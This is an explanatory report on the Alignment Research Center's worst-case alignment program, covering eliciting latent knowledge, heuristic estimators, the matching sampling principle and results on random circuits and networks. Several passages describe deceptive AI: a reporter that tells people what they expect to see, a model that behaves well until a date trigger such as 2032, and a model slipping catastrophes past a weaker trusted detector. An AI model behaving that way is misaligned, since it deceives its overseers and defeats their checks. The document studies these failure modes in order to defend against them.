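# Whether toy-model theory work on worst-case alignment has paid off

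## What is worst-case alignment theory, and who does it?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of the field works on existing systems, with researchers training a model, looking for bad behavior and adjusting the training. Researchers in worst-case alignment theory, a small branch of the field, look for a procedure that would work on any model that training could plausibly produce, including models nobody has built yet. They drop a proposal once someone describes a plausible model that defeats it. Nobody can yet analyze a large AI system mathematically, so they try out their ideas on toy models, which are circuits, formulas or networks simple enough to analyze exactly or almost exactly.

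The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs the main program of this kind. Critics object that little of its work is applied to frontier models, the most capable current AI systems. Judging that objection requires knowing how ARC's method works and how it led a group worried about superhuman AI to study random circuits.

### The worst-case method

ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes the method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker then describes a situation in which the strategy would produce a bad model, without having to show that the situation is likely. The builder can reply that the situation is incoherent or that training would still produce a good model. If the reply fails, the builder has to start again with a new proposal.

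The report's running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then carries out whichever actions lead to footage that people judge to be good. But some actions produce good footage by tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake. People watching the footage of a swap see only a diamond, although the predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its calculations to predict the footage correctly.

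A natural proposal is to add a "reporter" to the predictor, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer, and hope it stays honest on hard ones.

The breaker replies that two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred about the room into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that instead. In the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers. When the system finds a swap too clever for people to notice, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Nothing in the training rules this reporter out, and any mistakes by the human labelers would favor it, because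 it reproduces those mistakes and the direct translator does not.

To make the counterexample precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. They concede that a real network would be much messier, but argue that such a predictor is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so a strategy meant for the worst case has to handle it. This argument justifies studying simple cases, because failure on one is enough to rule out a method that must work everywhere. Handling a simple case is much weaker evidence that a method works, and the 2021 report treats success on every simple case the researchers can think of as a first step, with experiments on messier systems to follow.

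The report describes several more rounds. In one repair, a person plans the tampering and then labels the results, so the labels reflect knowledge an observer would lack. A reporter that makes the best possible inference using human concepts still passes, and it still fails once the AI exploits some fact of physics that no person understands. Another repair first uses AI assistants to extend human understanding. The breaker answers that ordinary training may acquire knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow. The AI would then know things that people still don't, and a bad reporter could go undetected.

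ARC insisted on the worst case because it feared that a strategy suited to human-level AI could fail soon after AI passed that level, with little warning and too little time to devise another. It also thought the worst case might be easier to work on, because researchers can reject ideas on paper without waiting for experiments. ARC acknowledges on its website that the approach can miss strategies that would succeed by exploiting structure that realistic models happen to have. For example, a method that fails on a contrived Bayes net might work on every system anyone builds.

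In December 2021, ARC hoped to make significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. The paper it published in November 2022 addressed a more basic question.

### Heuristic arguments

The two reporters give the same answer to every training question, so no test on those questions can tell them apart. They differ in how they reach their answers. A method for distinguishing them therefore needs an explanation of *why* a network produces its output, ideally one precise enough for a computer to use. A mathematical proof would be the most rigorous explanation, but ARC's researchers expect that proofs about complex machine-learning systems will be impossible to find.

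They looked instead to a looser kind of reasoning that mathematicians and physicists already use. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates it with twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, but nobody can prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime. If we know of no connection between the two events, it is sensible to multiply their probabilities. This gives 1/(ln N)², or about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs below N. Some connections are known, however. For instance, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Allowing for the known connections raises the estimate by about 30%, and the corrected estimate appears to agree with the actual counts.

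Such a "heuristic argument" can also be badly wrong. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 implies that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. But one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. A heuristic argument gives a best guess based on the connections noticed so far, and a new observation can overturn it.

The paper's goal is a program that reasons this way, called a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. The paper lists six properties the estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the parts, and an irrelevant argument should not change its estimate. According to the paper, no estimator with all six properties was known.

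As a simple place to practice they proposed boolean circuits, which take in zeros and ones and combine them with operations such as AND and OR. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. Their smallest example has three inputs and ends in an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two values entering it is 1. Those two values come from a pair of AND gates. If one treats every gate as independent of the others, each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, and the estimate for the whole circuit is

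(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47.

The true figure is 2/8, since the circuit outputs 1 on only two of its eight possible inputs. The estimate is wrong because the two AND gates share an input, so their outputs tend to agree. A better estimator would track that correlation. The paper includes one that accepts "advice" about which correlations to track, but it often returns impossible probabilities, below 0 or above 1. So even for circuits, the 2022 paper mostly stated an open problem.

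### Networks and sampling

With three binary inputs, anyone can find the true answer by trying all eight cases. A neural network has far too many possible inputs for that, so researchers usually run it on a random sample of them.

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a separate *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A network made only of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. *Training* means adjusting the weights in many small steps so that the outputs on a set of examples move closer to the desired ones. A *random network* has weights that were drawn at random and never trained. It does nothing useful, but its statistics are much easier to study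 than those of a trained network.

Researchers measure the computation needed to run a network in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. A layer that turns 256 numbers into 256 others has 256² weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and roughly one addition, so the layer uses about 131,000 FLOPs. Four such layers use a little over half a million FLOPs for each input.

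Suppose someone wants the network's average output over all possible inputs. *Monte Carlo sampling* means drawing N inputs at random, running the network on each and averaging the results. The usual measure of accuracy is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared gap between estimate and truth. If the output has variance σ² from one input to the next, the sum of N independent outputs has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so

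mean squared error = σ²/N, and typical error = σ/√N.

The error therefore shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples. Halving it takes four times as many samples, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. If a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs and a naive argument predicts 50%, σ is about 0.5, so 10,000 samples give a typical error of 0.005, just small enough to reveal the discrepancy. Sampling is hard to beat because the formula holds for any network, however complicated.

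Sampling is weakest on rare events. An output that occurs once in a million inputs takes about a million runs to appear once. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues gave the extreme example of distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², which would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, while for many circuits a heuristic argument can do it with exponentially less work.

### The 2025 turn

For some time after the 2022 paper, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) kept a broad aim. It described this aim as combining mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers, with formal verification, which proves that a program behaves as specified. It was hard to know when a method was good enough. Eric Neyman writes in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) that the group had no particular benchmark for its progress before that year. Its new benchmark was to estimate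 a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same compute. ARC's conjecture that this is always possible, given suitable advice, is called the matching sampling principle.

The estimate has to be *mechanistic*, a word ARC has not formally defined. Neyman gives an example in which a crude argument from a network's structure puts its average output at 0. Someone then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets a 1 every time. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, counting the 100 known outputs and keeping the estimate of 0 for the rest, because there is no known structural reason for them to behave the same way. To give the higher answer, it would need an explanation of why the network outputs 1. This caution, which looks perverse here, comes from the worry about the human simulator,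 whose good record on easy questions is no evidence that it will be honest on hard ones.

These explanations are meant to be read by an algorithm rather than a person. Neyman expects that one could be as large as the network it describes and just as incomprehensible. The 2025 work began with a random geometric problem, then moved to random MLPs and, in parallel, two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. The agenda changed so quickly that ARC cautions in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that its two previous public overviews leave out much of what it now considers central.

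### Who does the work

ARC's program is small, with five full-time researchers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer) and one person in operations as of September 2026. Visitors and outside collaborators also contribute. One visitor, who spent two weeks there and wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), had known ARC by reputation as unusually theoretical and abstract. ARC once did more practical work too. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, began as an ARC project called ARC Evals and is now separate.

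Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist by training, founded ARC in 2021. He had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their outputs. He later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says his main focus for the next six months will be the core research agenda, with Hilton staying on as vice president of research.

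Christiano also has commitments outside ARC. According to the same post, he spends one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee. He was still head of ARC when Patel (2026) interviewed him that November in *Paul Christiano*. ARC has a team of five, so how he spends his week makes a real difference to the pace of its research.

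Christiano sees ARC's agenda as closest to the most ambitious kind of mechanistic interpretability, which aims to understand networks well enough that developers could train against the findings. He thinks the two deserve the same sort of analysis, and that ARC's approach is significantly more likely to succeed. Neyman says most other interpretability research aims only to give people a partial understanding of a network.

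## Why study toy networks if the worry is frontier models?

Under ARC's plan, developers would estimate from a frontier model's weights how often it does something catastrophic, then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. Nobody can yet make such an estimate for a frontier model, so ARC started with random networks, the simplest case.

### Training against a catastrophe detector

Neyman sets out the plan in his 2025 post for the Alignment Research Center. A model M takes an input x, such as an engineering request, and returns an output M(x). A second program, the catastrophe detector C, examines the output and returns 1 if it looks catastrophic and 0 if it does not. When the inputs come from some distribution D, the probability that the detector fires is the average of those zeros and ones:

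E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

Developers adjust D to raise this number, which steers D toward situations where the model misbehaves, and adjust M to lower the number. This extends adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the failures away. Ordinary adversarial training needs an input that actually causes a failure, but this method can use a distribution on which failure has only a small probability, provided someone can estimate that probability. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) therefore describes minimizing such an estimate as a generalization of adversarial training.

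The plan needs a good detector. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) requires that the detector have a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe and that a useful model be able to avoid setting it off almost entirely. ARC's default candidate is a weaker, trusted AI with extra time to think, permission to question the stronger model and the ability to run its own experiments. This detector could miss most catastrophes and still be useful, because a model that deliberately attempts them would set it off more often than a harmless one. But if the stronger model can identify catastrophic actions that the detector can never recognize, it can take those and get a perfect score. False alarms are also a problem if they are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes. ARC hopes to strengthen the detector with mechanistic anomaly detection,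 which would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason. In 2024 it had not made this a priority, because it thought the plan was more likely to fail at the estimation problem.

Developers could instead run the detector on every output after release. But it may cost far more to run than the model, and in an emergency there may be no safe fallback when it flags an output. ARC therefore wants to remove the behavior during training.

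A tiny probability of catastrophe in training can matter because it may become a large one later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 and behaves well until it is. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they feed it, but a capable model would probably notice other inconsistencies. They could also randomize the details they cannot predict, such as the president's name, and hope that a few of the resulting documents are convincing. But they might never draw a convincing one, and the probability of catastrophe might be tiny on the whole distribution even though it would be close to 1 in the real 2032.

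A good estimator would help only if the testers' distribution included the dangerous situation. ARC acknowledges that a deceptive model might behave well until an event that its testers had not thought of or could not imitate. ARC responds that the estimator must eventually have as much information about likely future inputs as the model has, which is itself a demanding requirement.

### Why structure can beat sampling

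If the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, a billion sampled runs will almost certainly look like a perfectly safe model's, so training will have nothing to correct.

Neyman gives an example in which looking inside the system solves this problem. Suppose the detector's internals show that it fires only when three conditions all hold. The structure of the model and the input distribution shows that the conditions are independent, and each has a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then

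10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one catastrophe. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about a million runs each, or three million in total. A precise estimate would take more runs with either method, but measuring the conditions separately would still take far fewer.

The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose that whenever the first condition holds, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other two both hold. The true probability is then 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the error. A deceptive model could easily have such a hidden connection, since a plan to cause harm would bring about several conditions together. The estimator therefore needs an account of the network that includes any important connections between its parts.

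### The matching sampling principle

Under ARC's matching sampling principle, an adequate account always exists. To state the principle in full, write M_θ for the model and detector combined, where θ stands for all the parameters. The principle holds that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is advice π, such that at every tolerance ε:

- The advice has length at most O(|θ|), a constant multiple of the number of parameters.
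- The estimator runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), about what sampling needs to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- The error is no worse than that of sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- The estimator is mechanistic, in ARC's informal sense of the word.

The right-hand side of the error condition is the usual σ²/N, with N = 1/ε² samples, averaged over the extra input c.

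ARC added this input, which it calls the context, to close a loophole. In the first version of the principle, the advice could state the network's average output and the estimator could copy it. Now the advice is fixed before c is drawn at random, and the estimator must give the average over x for that c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, one for each c, which is too many for the advice to list. An estimator that uses the network's structure should still be able to work out most of them. ARC requires accuracy only on average over c because some networks could run c as a computer program. Accuracy on every c would then require predicting what every possible program does, without any advice about that program.

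Neyman illustrates why advice should be enough with a circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 1 about 49% of the time. One possible explanation is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 possible settings happen to give a 1. Advice that the other 90 bits are irrelevant is enough for the estimator to get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 settings. That takes about a tenth of the runs that sampling needs to notice that the rate isn't 50%. If the estimator has time for only 512 settings, it should count those and assume that half of the rest give a 1. It would then do only slightly better than sampling, so the general principle is only that an estimator with advice can match sampling.

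Preventing catastrophes requires an estimator that does much better than sampling. When the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸, a billion samples have a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. An estimator that always returned zero would be off by only 10⁻¹⁸, well within the principle's error bound, but it would be useless for training. ARC is relying on the further hope that a mechanistic estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The three-conditions example makes this plausible, but the principle does not imply it.

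### Finding the explanation

Developers can use an explanation only if they can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, which it calls "train and explain." A training algorithm T starts from a random seed and produces the parameters θ. An explaining algorithm E starts from the same seed, so it can follow every step of the training, and produces the advice π. E may take at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. If E takes as long as T, explaining the network doubles the total computing time. Neyman considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, although the principle would also allow E to take ten or a hundred times as long as T.

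The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to follow a network's training because the finished weights may be too hard to interpret. In his 2026 overview for ARC, Mike Winer writes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights can obscure its workings in the same way, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. An algorithm that recorded each piece of structure as training added it would not have to unscramble anything. But it would need access to the whole training run, so ARC could not apply it to a frontier model without the developer's cooperation.

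In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano reduces the strategy to two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he puts at less than 50-50, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His main reason for hope is that mathematicians, working by hand, have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably managed to explain them. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training, now finds much more complicated patterns in neural networks, and perhaps it could find the explanations too. But mathematicians sometimes take centuries to explain a pattern, and ARC needs explanations at roughly the speed of training.

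Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI reaches that level. If they do, he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

### The full pipeline

A working estimator would be only one part of the system ARC has in mind. Winer lists five ingredients and is frank about how far each has progressed.

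| Ingredient | What it would do | State of the work, according to Winer |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | Predict a network's behavior from a description of its computation | ARC can beat sampling on random MLPs and still learns important lessons from each new architecture |
| Tools for identifying structure | Detect structure as training adds it, and turn it into advice | ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example |
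| Methods for real-world data | Handle inputs like those people send to ChatGPT | ARC has done little concrete work but now has well-defined technical questions |
| Something to align to | Give a mathematically defined score to outputs or outcomes | Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | Tell whether an output looks good for the right reasons | Nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and it is mostly on hold |

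The need for real-world data seems to conflict with ARC's ban on generalizing from samples. Analyzing a network's weights won't reveal how often people ask for help with homework, so someone has to look at the requests. Winer would allow sampling of the world but not of the model. Training has pushed the model to look good to people and may have pushed it to fool them, but nothing has optimized the world in that way unless someone has tampered with the data.

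In his simplest example, the input is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. Given T samples, one can estimate the mean and then calculate the network's average output over the Gaussian with that mean. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as it does when running the network on all T samples, but is smaller by a constant factor. The advantage depends on choosing the right family of distributions, which is easy in this example but much harder for everything people might type into a chatbot.

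Identifying structure is the more immediate gap. Winer says good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag." ARC cannot try to identify structure in a frontier model until it can do so in something much smaller.

### Reasons for starting small

ARC tried language models first. In its 2024 experiments on small transformers, which use the same architecture as modern chatbots, searching for dangerous inputs worked better than ARC's methods for analyzing the model's internals. According to Hilton, ARC then went back to simpler models where it could look for the best possible algorithm and prove results about it.

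A simple case can be decisive, as in the game between builder and breaker. The matching sampling principle covers every architecture, so a single random circuit would refute it if no mechanistic estimator could match sampling on that circuit. Hilton says the method should ultimately handle any formal system, including a Python interpreter, because a deployed AI may write and run code. *My research methodology*, an early post on the approach, concedes that the worst-case standard may be impossible to meet.

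Researchers can also check their answers on small networks. They can run the smallest circuits on every input, and for larger networks they can get very close to the true average by sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion, to compute the reference for each network. That was far more computation than any method under test could use, so errors in the reference hardly affected the comparison. Neither check is possible for a frontier model whose chance of catastrophe may be 10⁻¹⁸, so a method would have to be shown to work on cases with known answers before anyone could rely on it there.

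Transformers are still too hard, which is a better reason to begin with random MLPs than the possibility that ARC's results will outlast today's architectures. An estimator designed around one company's transformer could become useless when the company changes its design, while a principle about all computations would still apply. But Christiano's own forecast suggests that results about transformers might also remain useful for a long time. He thinks what he wrote about future AI in 2016, before transformers existed, describes AI in 2026 well, and he suspects the remaining changes before broadly superhuman AI will be even smaller.

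### The base case and the inductive step

Neural networks start with random weights, so a method for random networks could be the first stage of a method for trained ones. In May 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compared this plan to a proof by induction. The base case would show that the method works on the untrained network, and the inductive step would show that if it works at one stage of training, it also works after the next gradient step. ARC calls its result on wide random MLPs "part of" the base case.

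That result uses cumulant propagation, which treats the activations in each layer as roughly Gaussian and tracks the lowest-order departures from that approximation. In a wide random network, the higher-order departures are small enough to leave out. Training can make some of them large, but tracking every higher-order departure is impractical. A layer of 256 neurons has about 4.3 billion (256⁴) fourth-order cumulants, though many are duplicates. ARC suspects that advice could specify which ones the estimator should track.

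The inductive step would then be a rule that takes good advice for the current weights and produces good advice for the weights after one more gradient step. The rule must run in about the time the gradient step takes, keep the advice no larger than the network, and keep errors from accumulating. If every update multiplied the estimator's error by 1.0001, then 100,000 updates would multiply it by about 22,000. Ordinary induction does not have this problem because its claim is either true or false at each stage. ARC does not yet have a general rule that meets these requirements.

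It does have an idea of what the advice might look like. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected to perform well, and a random part. The advice would describe a more structured distribution from which the actual weights look like a typical draw, and a method for random networks could then be applied to them. Neyman proposes a related approach based on compression. If a network has structure that would mislead the estimator, the network should have a shorter description from which a computer can quickly rebuild it. That description would be the advice, and the estimator would only have to work on objects that nobody can efficiently compress further.

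If the compression idea worked, solving the random case would be a large part of solving the trained case. But the Alignment Research Center does not think it works quite as stated. A network might first apply a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The structure that matters could then be in the function's output, and compressing the weights would miss it. Neyman is also unsure whether an algorithm could learn the compression alongside training.

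A base case provides no logical support for an inductive step. The claim that a whole number is less than 1,000 holds for 1 through 999 but fails at 1,000. ARC's result is still some evidence. Random networks have the least structure to find, so failure there would have counted heavily against the approach, and it was not obvious beforehand that any mechanistic method could beat sampling on them. But the algorithm for random MLPs uses no advice, so its success is very little evidence about whether advice can keep up with training. ARC wrote in 2024 that treating a trained network as a random one would give a "terrible estimate" of its chance of catastrophe.

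The base case is also incomplete. Wu and colleagues do not know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on random MLPs as the number of layers grows without limit, or on networks of fixed width as the required accuracy increases. Random transformers are another problem. Even if ARC solved random networks completely, the part it expects to be much harder would remain.

The most direct evidence about the inductive step would come from small networks that have learned a task. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He adds that ARC is prepared to drop any method that does not scale as well as training.

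## What has been shown about random circuits and formulas?

ARC's simplest test cases are circuits, geometric shapes and logical formulas, none of which involve training. ARC conjectures that surprising behavior in circuits always has an explanation, but nobody has proved or refuted this. For several kinds of random shapes and formulas, it has algorithms that roughly match sampling, though it has released the details only as working notes.

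### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but if 3 made up 11% of the digits, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The reason could be a convincing heuristic argument instead of a proof.

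The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) gives a precise version of this idea as a conjecture about reversible circuits that take in 3n bits and return 3n bits. Every gate in a reversible circuit turns different inputs into different outputs, so the circuit can always run backward. A circuit has the surprising property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

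There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffled all the possible strings at random, each of those inputs would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about a million inputs should give such an output, and the chance that none does is about 10^(−455,000). ARC builds a random circuit from n² layers of n randomly wired gates, each picked from the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. For n = 20, this gives at most about 10^(70,000) circuits, so we wouldn't expect any of them to have P by luck.

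Some circuits do have P, however. One that simply flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with P has some structure that explains it, and that a short string can describe this structure. Formally, there is a checker V that takes a circuit C and an explanation π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C that has P, there is an explanation π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
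- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no explanation makes V accept.

ARC suspects that the explanation could be nearly as short as the description of the circuit itself.

An earlier version used ordinary circuits with one output, and its surprising property was that the circuit always outputs 1. This was a poor test because many deep random circuits give the same output on every input, so the property isn't surprising. The checker could also ignore the explanation and run the circuit on a few random inputs. With property P, sampling may never find one of the rare inputs that break the pattern.

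The 99% in the second condition makes a large difference. To show that a circuit lacks P, one only has to produce an input that breaks the pattern, but nobody knows a similarly quick way to show that a circuit has P. P can also encode other hard problems. Take any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output. Then build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z, leaves z alone when D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z when D(x) = 0. The new circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote states this condition backward, but the slip doesn't affect the argument.)

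A checker that never accepted a circuit without P would therefore provide short certificates that a circuit never outputs 1. Such certificates always exist if and only if NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists believe is false.

ARC's checker has an easier task because it only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a way that might produce P. For example, it could accept any circuit with a very odd mix of gates. It will also accept some circuits that lack P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, so the chance of P rises to about 1/e, or 37%. The checker must accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and it may be unable to distinguish them from those that don't.

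### Attempts to settle the conjecture

ARC proved a similar statement in a simpler setting before it turned to circuits. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, it describes random graphs with three groups of n points, where each possible link between two groups is present with probability about 1/√n. Such a graph usually has about n^1.5 triangles, with a standard deviation of about n^0.75, so a graph with slightly more than n^1.75 triangles is more than n standard deviations above the average. ARC found a linear-time checker that accepts a short explanation for every graph with that many triangles and almost never accepts a random graph.

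Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons and to permanents, which are quantities calculated from square tables of numbers. ARC decided these settings were too simple to reveal much about explanations in general.

ARC has only run small experiments on reversible circuits. It generated small random circuits that had P, and in each case the reason the circuit had P was obvious from looking at it. This is weak evidence, since a small circuit has little room for complicated structure.

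ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and so can't be proved from them, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. Refuting the conjecture would also be hard. The conjecture is true if NP = coNP, so a refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem (here P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time). More realistically, someone might refute the conjecture by assuming another widely believed but unproved statement.

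ARC reports that many theoretical computer scientists expect the conjecture to be false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a response from outside ARC, shows that under an extra assumption the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. In that version, the checker rejects any desired share below 100% of the circuits that lack P, though the explanations and the running time may grow very quickly. Its author is inclined to think the conjecture false. ARC replied that the stronger version also seemed plausible and that it saw no particular reason to believe the extra assumption. Another post, *refuting NCP*, offers counterexamples to early versions, but its author later noted that they "don't count."

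A more basic objection is that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than the calculation that confirms them. If you run enough arbitrary programs, for example, some will stop after exactly 100 steps for no interesting reason. ARC accepts this but says such facts are no more common than chance would predict. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. The conjecture is about a property so improbable that it shouldn't occur by chance even once among all the circuits of a given size.

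This reply depends on random reversible circuits behaving like random shuffles, which is also unproved. In their work on scrambling programs, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues rely on a related assumption that builds on an earlier conjecture by Gowers. ARC says it would have to abandon its own conjecture if P turned out to be common.

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 but had not worked on it directly for some time before publishing it. ARC still calls its belief in the conjecture partly "load-bearing" for its agenda and says that a refutation might lead it to change direction. Even a proof would support only the first of Christiano's two bets, that good explanations exist, and would not show that they are easy to find.

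### Intersections of random half-spaces

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made more measurable progress once it began comparing its algorithms with sampling. Neyman describes the first problem it tackled in his 2025 post for ARC. A vector v defines a half-space, the set of points x whose dot product with v is zero or more. Given k random vectors in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the chance that a random point lies in all k half-spaces. This is also the chance that every neuron is active in a one-layer ReLU network with those vectors as its weights. Because the vectors are untrained, the estimator needs no advice.

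Each half-space contains half of all points, so treating the half-spaces as independent gives an estimate of 2⁻ᵏ. But they are not exactly independent. In two dimensions, if two vectors are 60° apart, their half-spaces overlap in a 120° wedge, so the true chance is 1/3 rather than the estimated 1/4.

To do better, write h_t(x) for the function that is 1 inside the t-th half-space and 0 outside it. The answer is the average of the product h₁h₂⋯h_k. This product becomes more complicated with every factor, so ARC's algorithm keeps only a polynomial approximation to it:

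1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply the current polynomial by h_t for the next half-space. The result is no longer a polynomial, because h_t jumps from 0 to 1.
3. Replace the result with the polynomial of degree at most d that has the smallest mean squared error.
4. After all k half-spaces, calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

The two-dimensional example shows why this works. We can draw x from a Gaussian, since only its direction matters. If v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and d = 1, the best approximation to h₁ is 1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π). Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging gives

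1/4 + (v₁·v₂)/(2π) = 0.25 + 0.5/(2π) ≈ 0.330,

which is already close to the true value of 0.333. With d = 3, the estimate is 0.3329.

ARC chooses d to be the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², the number of samples the algorithm has to compete with. For n = 100 dimensions and a million samples, d is 3. A polynomial of that degree has about 177,000 coefficients, few enough for the algorithm to store.

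Step 3 was hard to do quickly. Ordinary regression would take about 1/ε⁴ operations for each half-space, or a trillion in this example, while sampling takes about n/ε², or 100 million. ARC found a faster method using Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. When x is Gaussian, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. This lets ARC calculate each coefficient separately and get the best degree-d approximation by dropping all higher-degree terms.

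The whole algorithm runs in time O(k(log 1/ε)²/ε²), compared with O(kn/ε²) for sampling. This is fast enough to match sampling unless 1/ε exceeds 2^√n. With n = 100 dimensions, that limit corresponds to about a million samples, but it rises quickly with n.

ARC says the algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice, but the comparison is with the simplest kind of sampling. Statisticians also use methods such as importance sampling, which draws the most informative inputs more often and then corrects for this. ARC believes mechanistic methods can beat these too, but the half-space result doesn't show that.

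### From half-spaces to random products

The same approach works for some other problems. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) considers functions of the form

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) ⋯ F(c_k, x),

where c₁ to c_k are random and the task is to estimate the average over x. For half-spaces, each factor indicates whether x lies in one of them.

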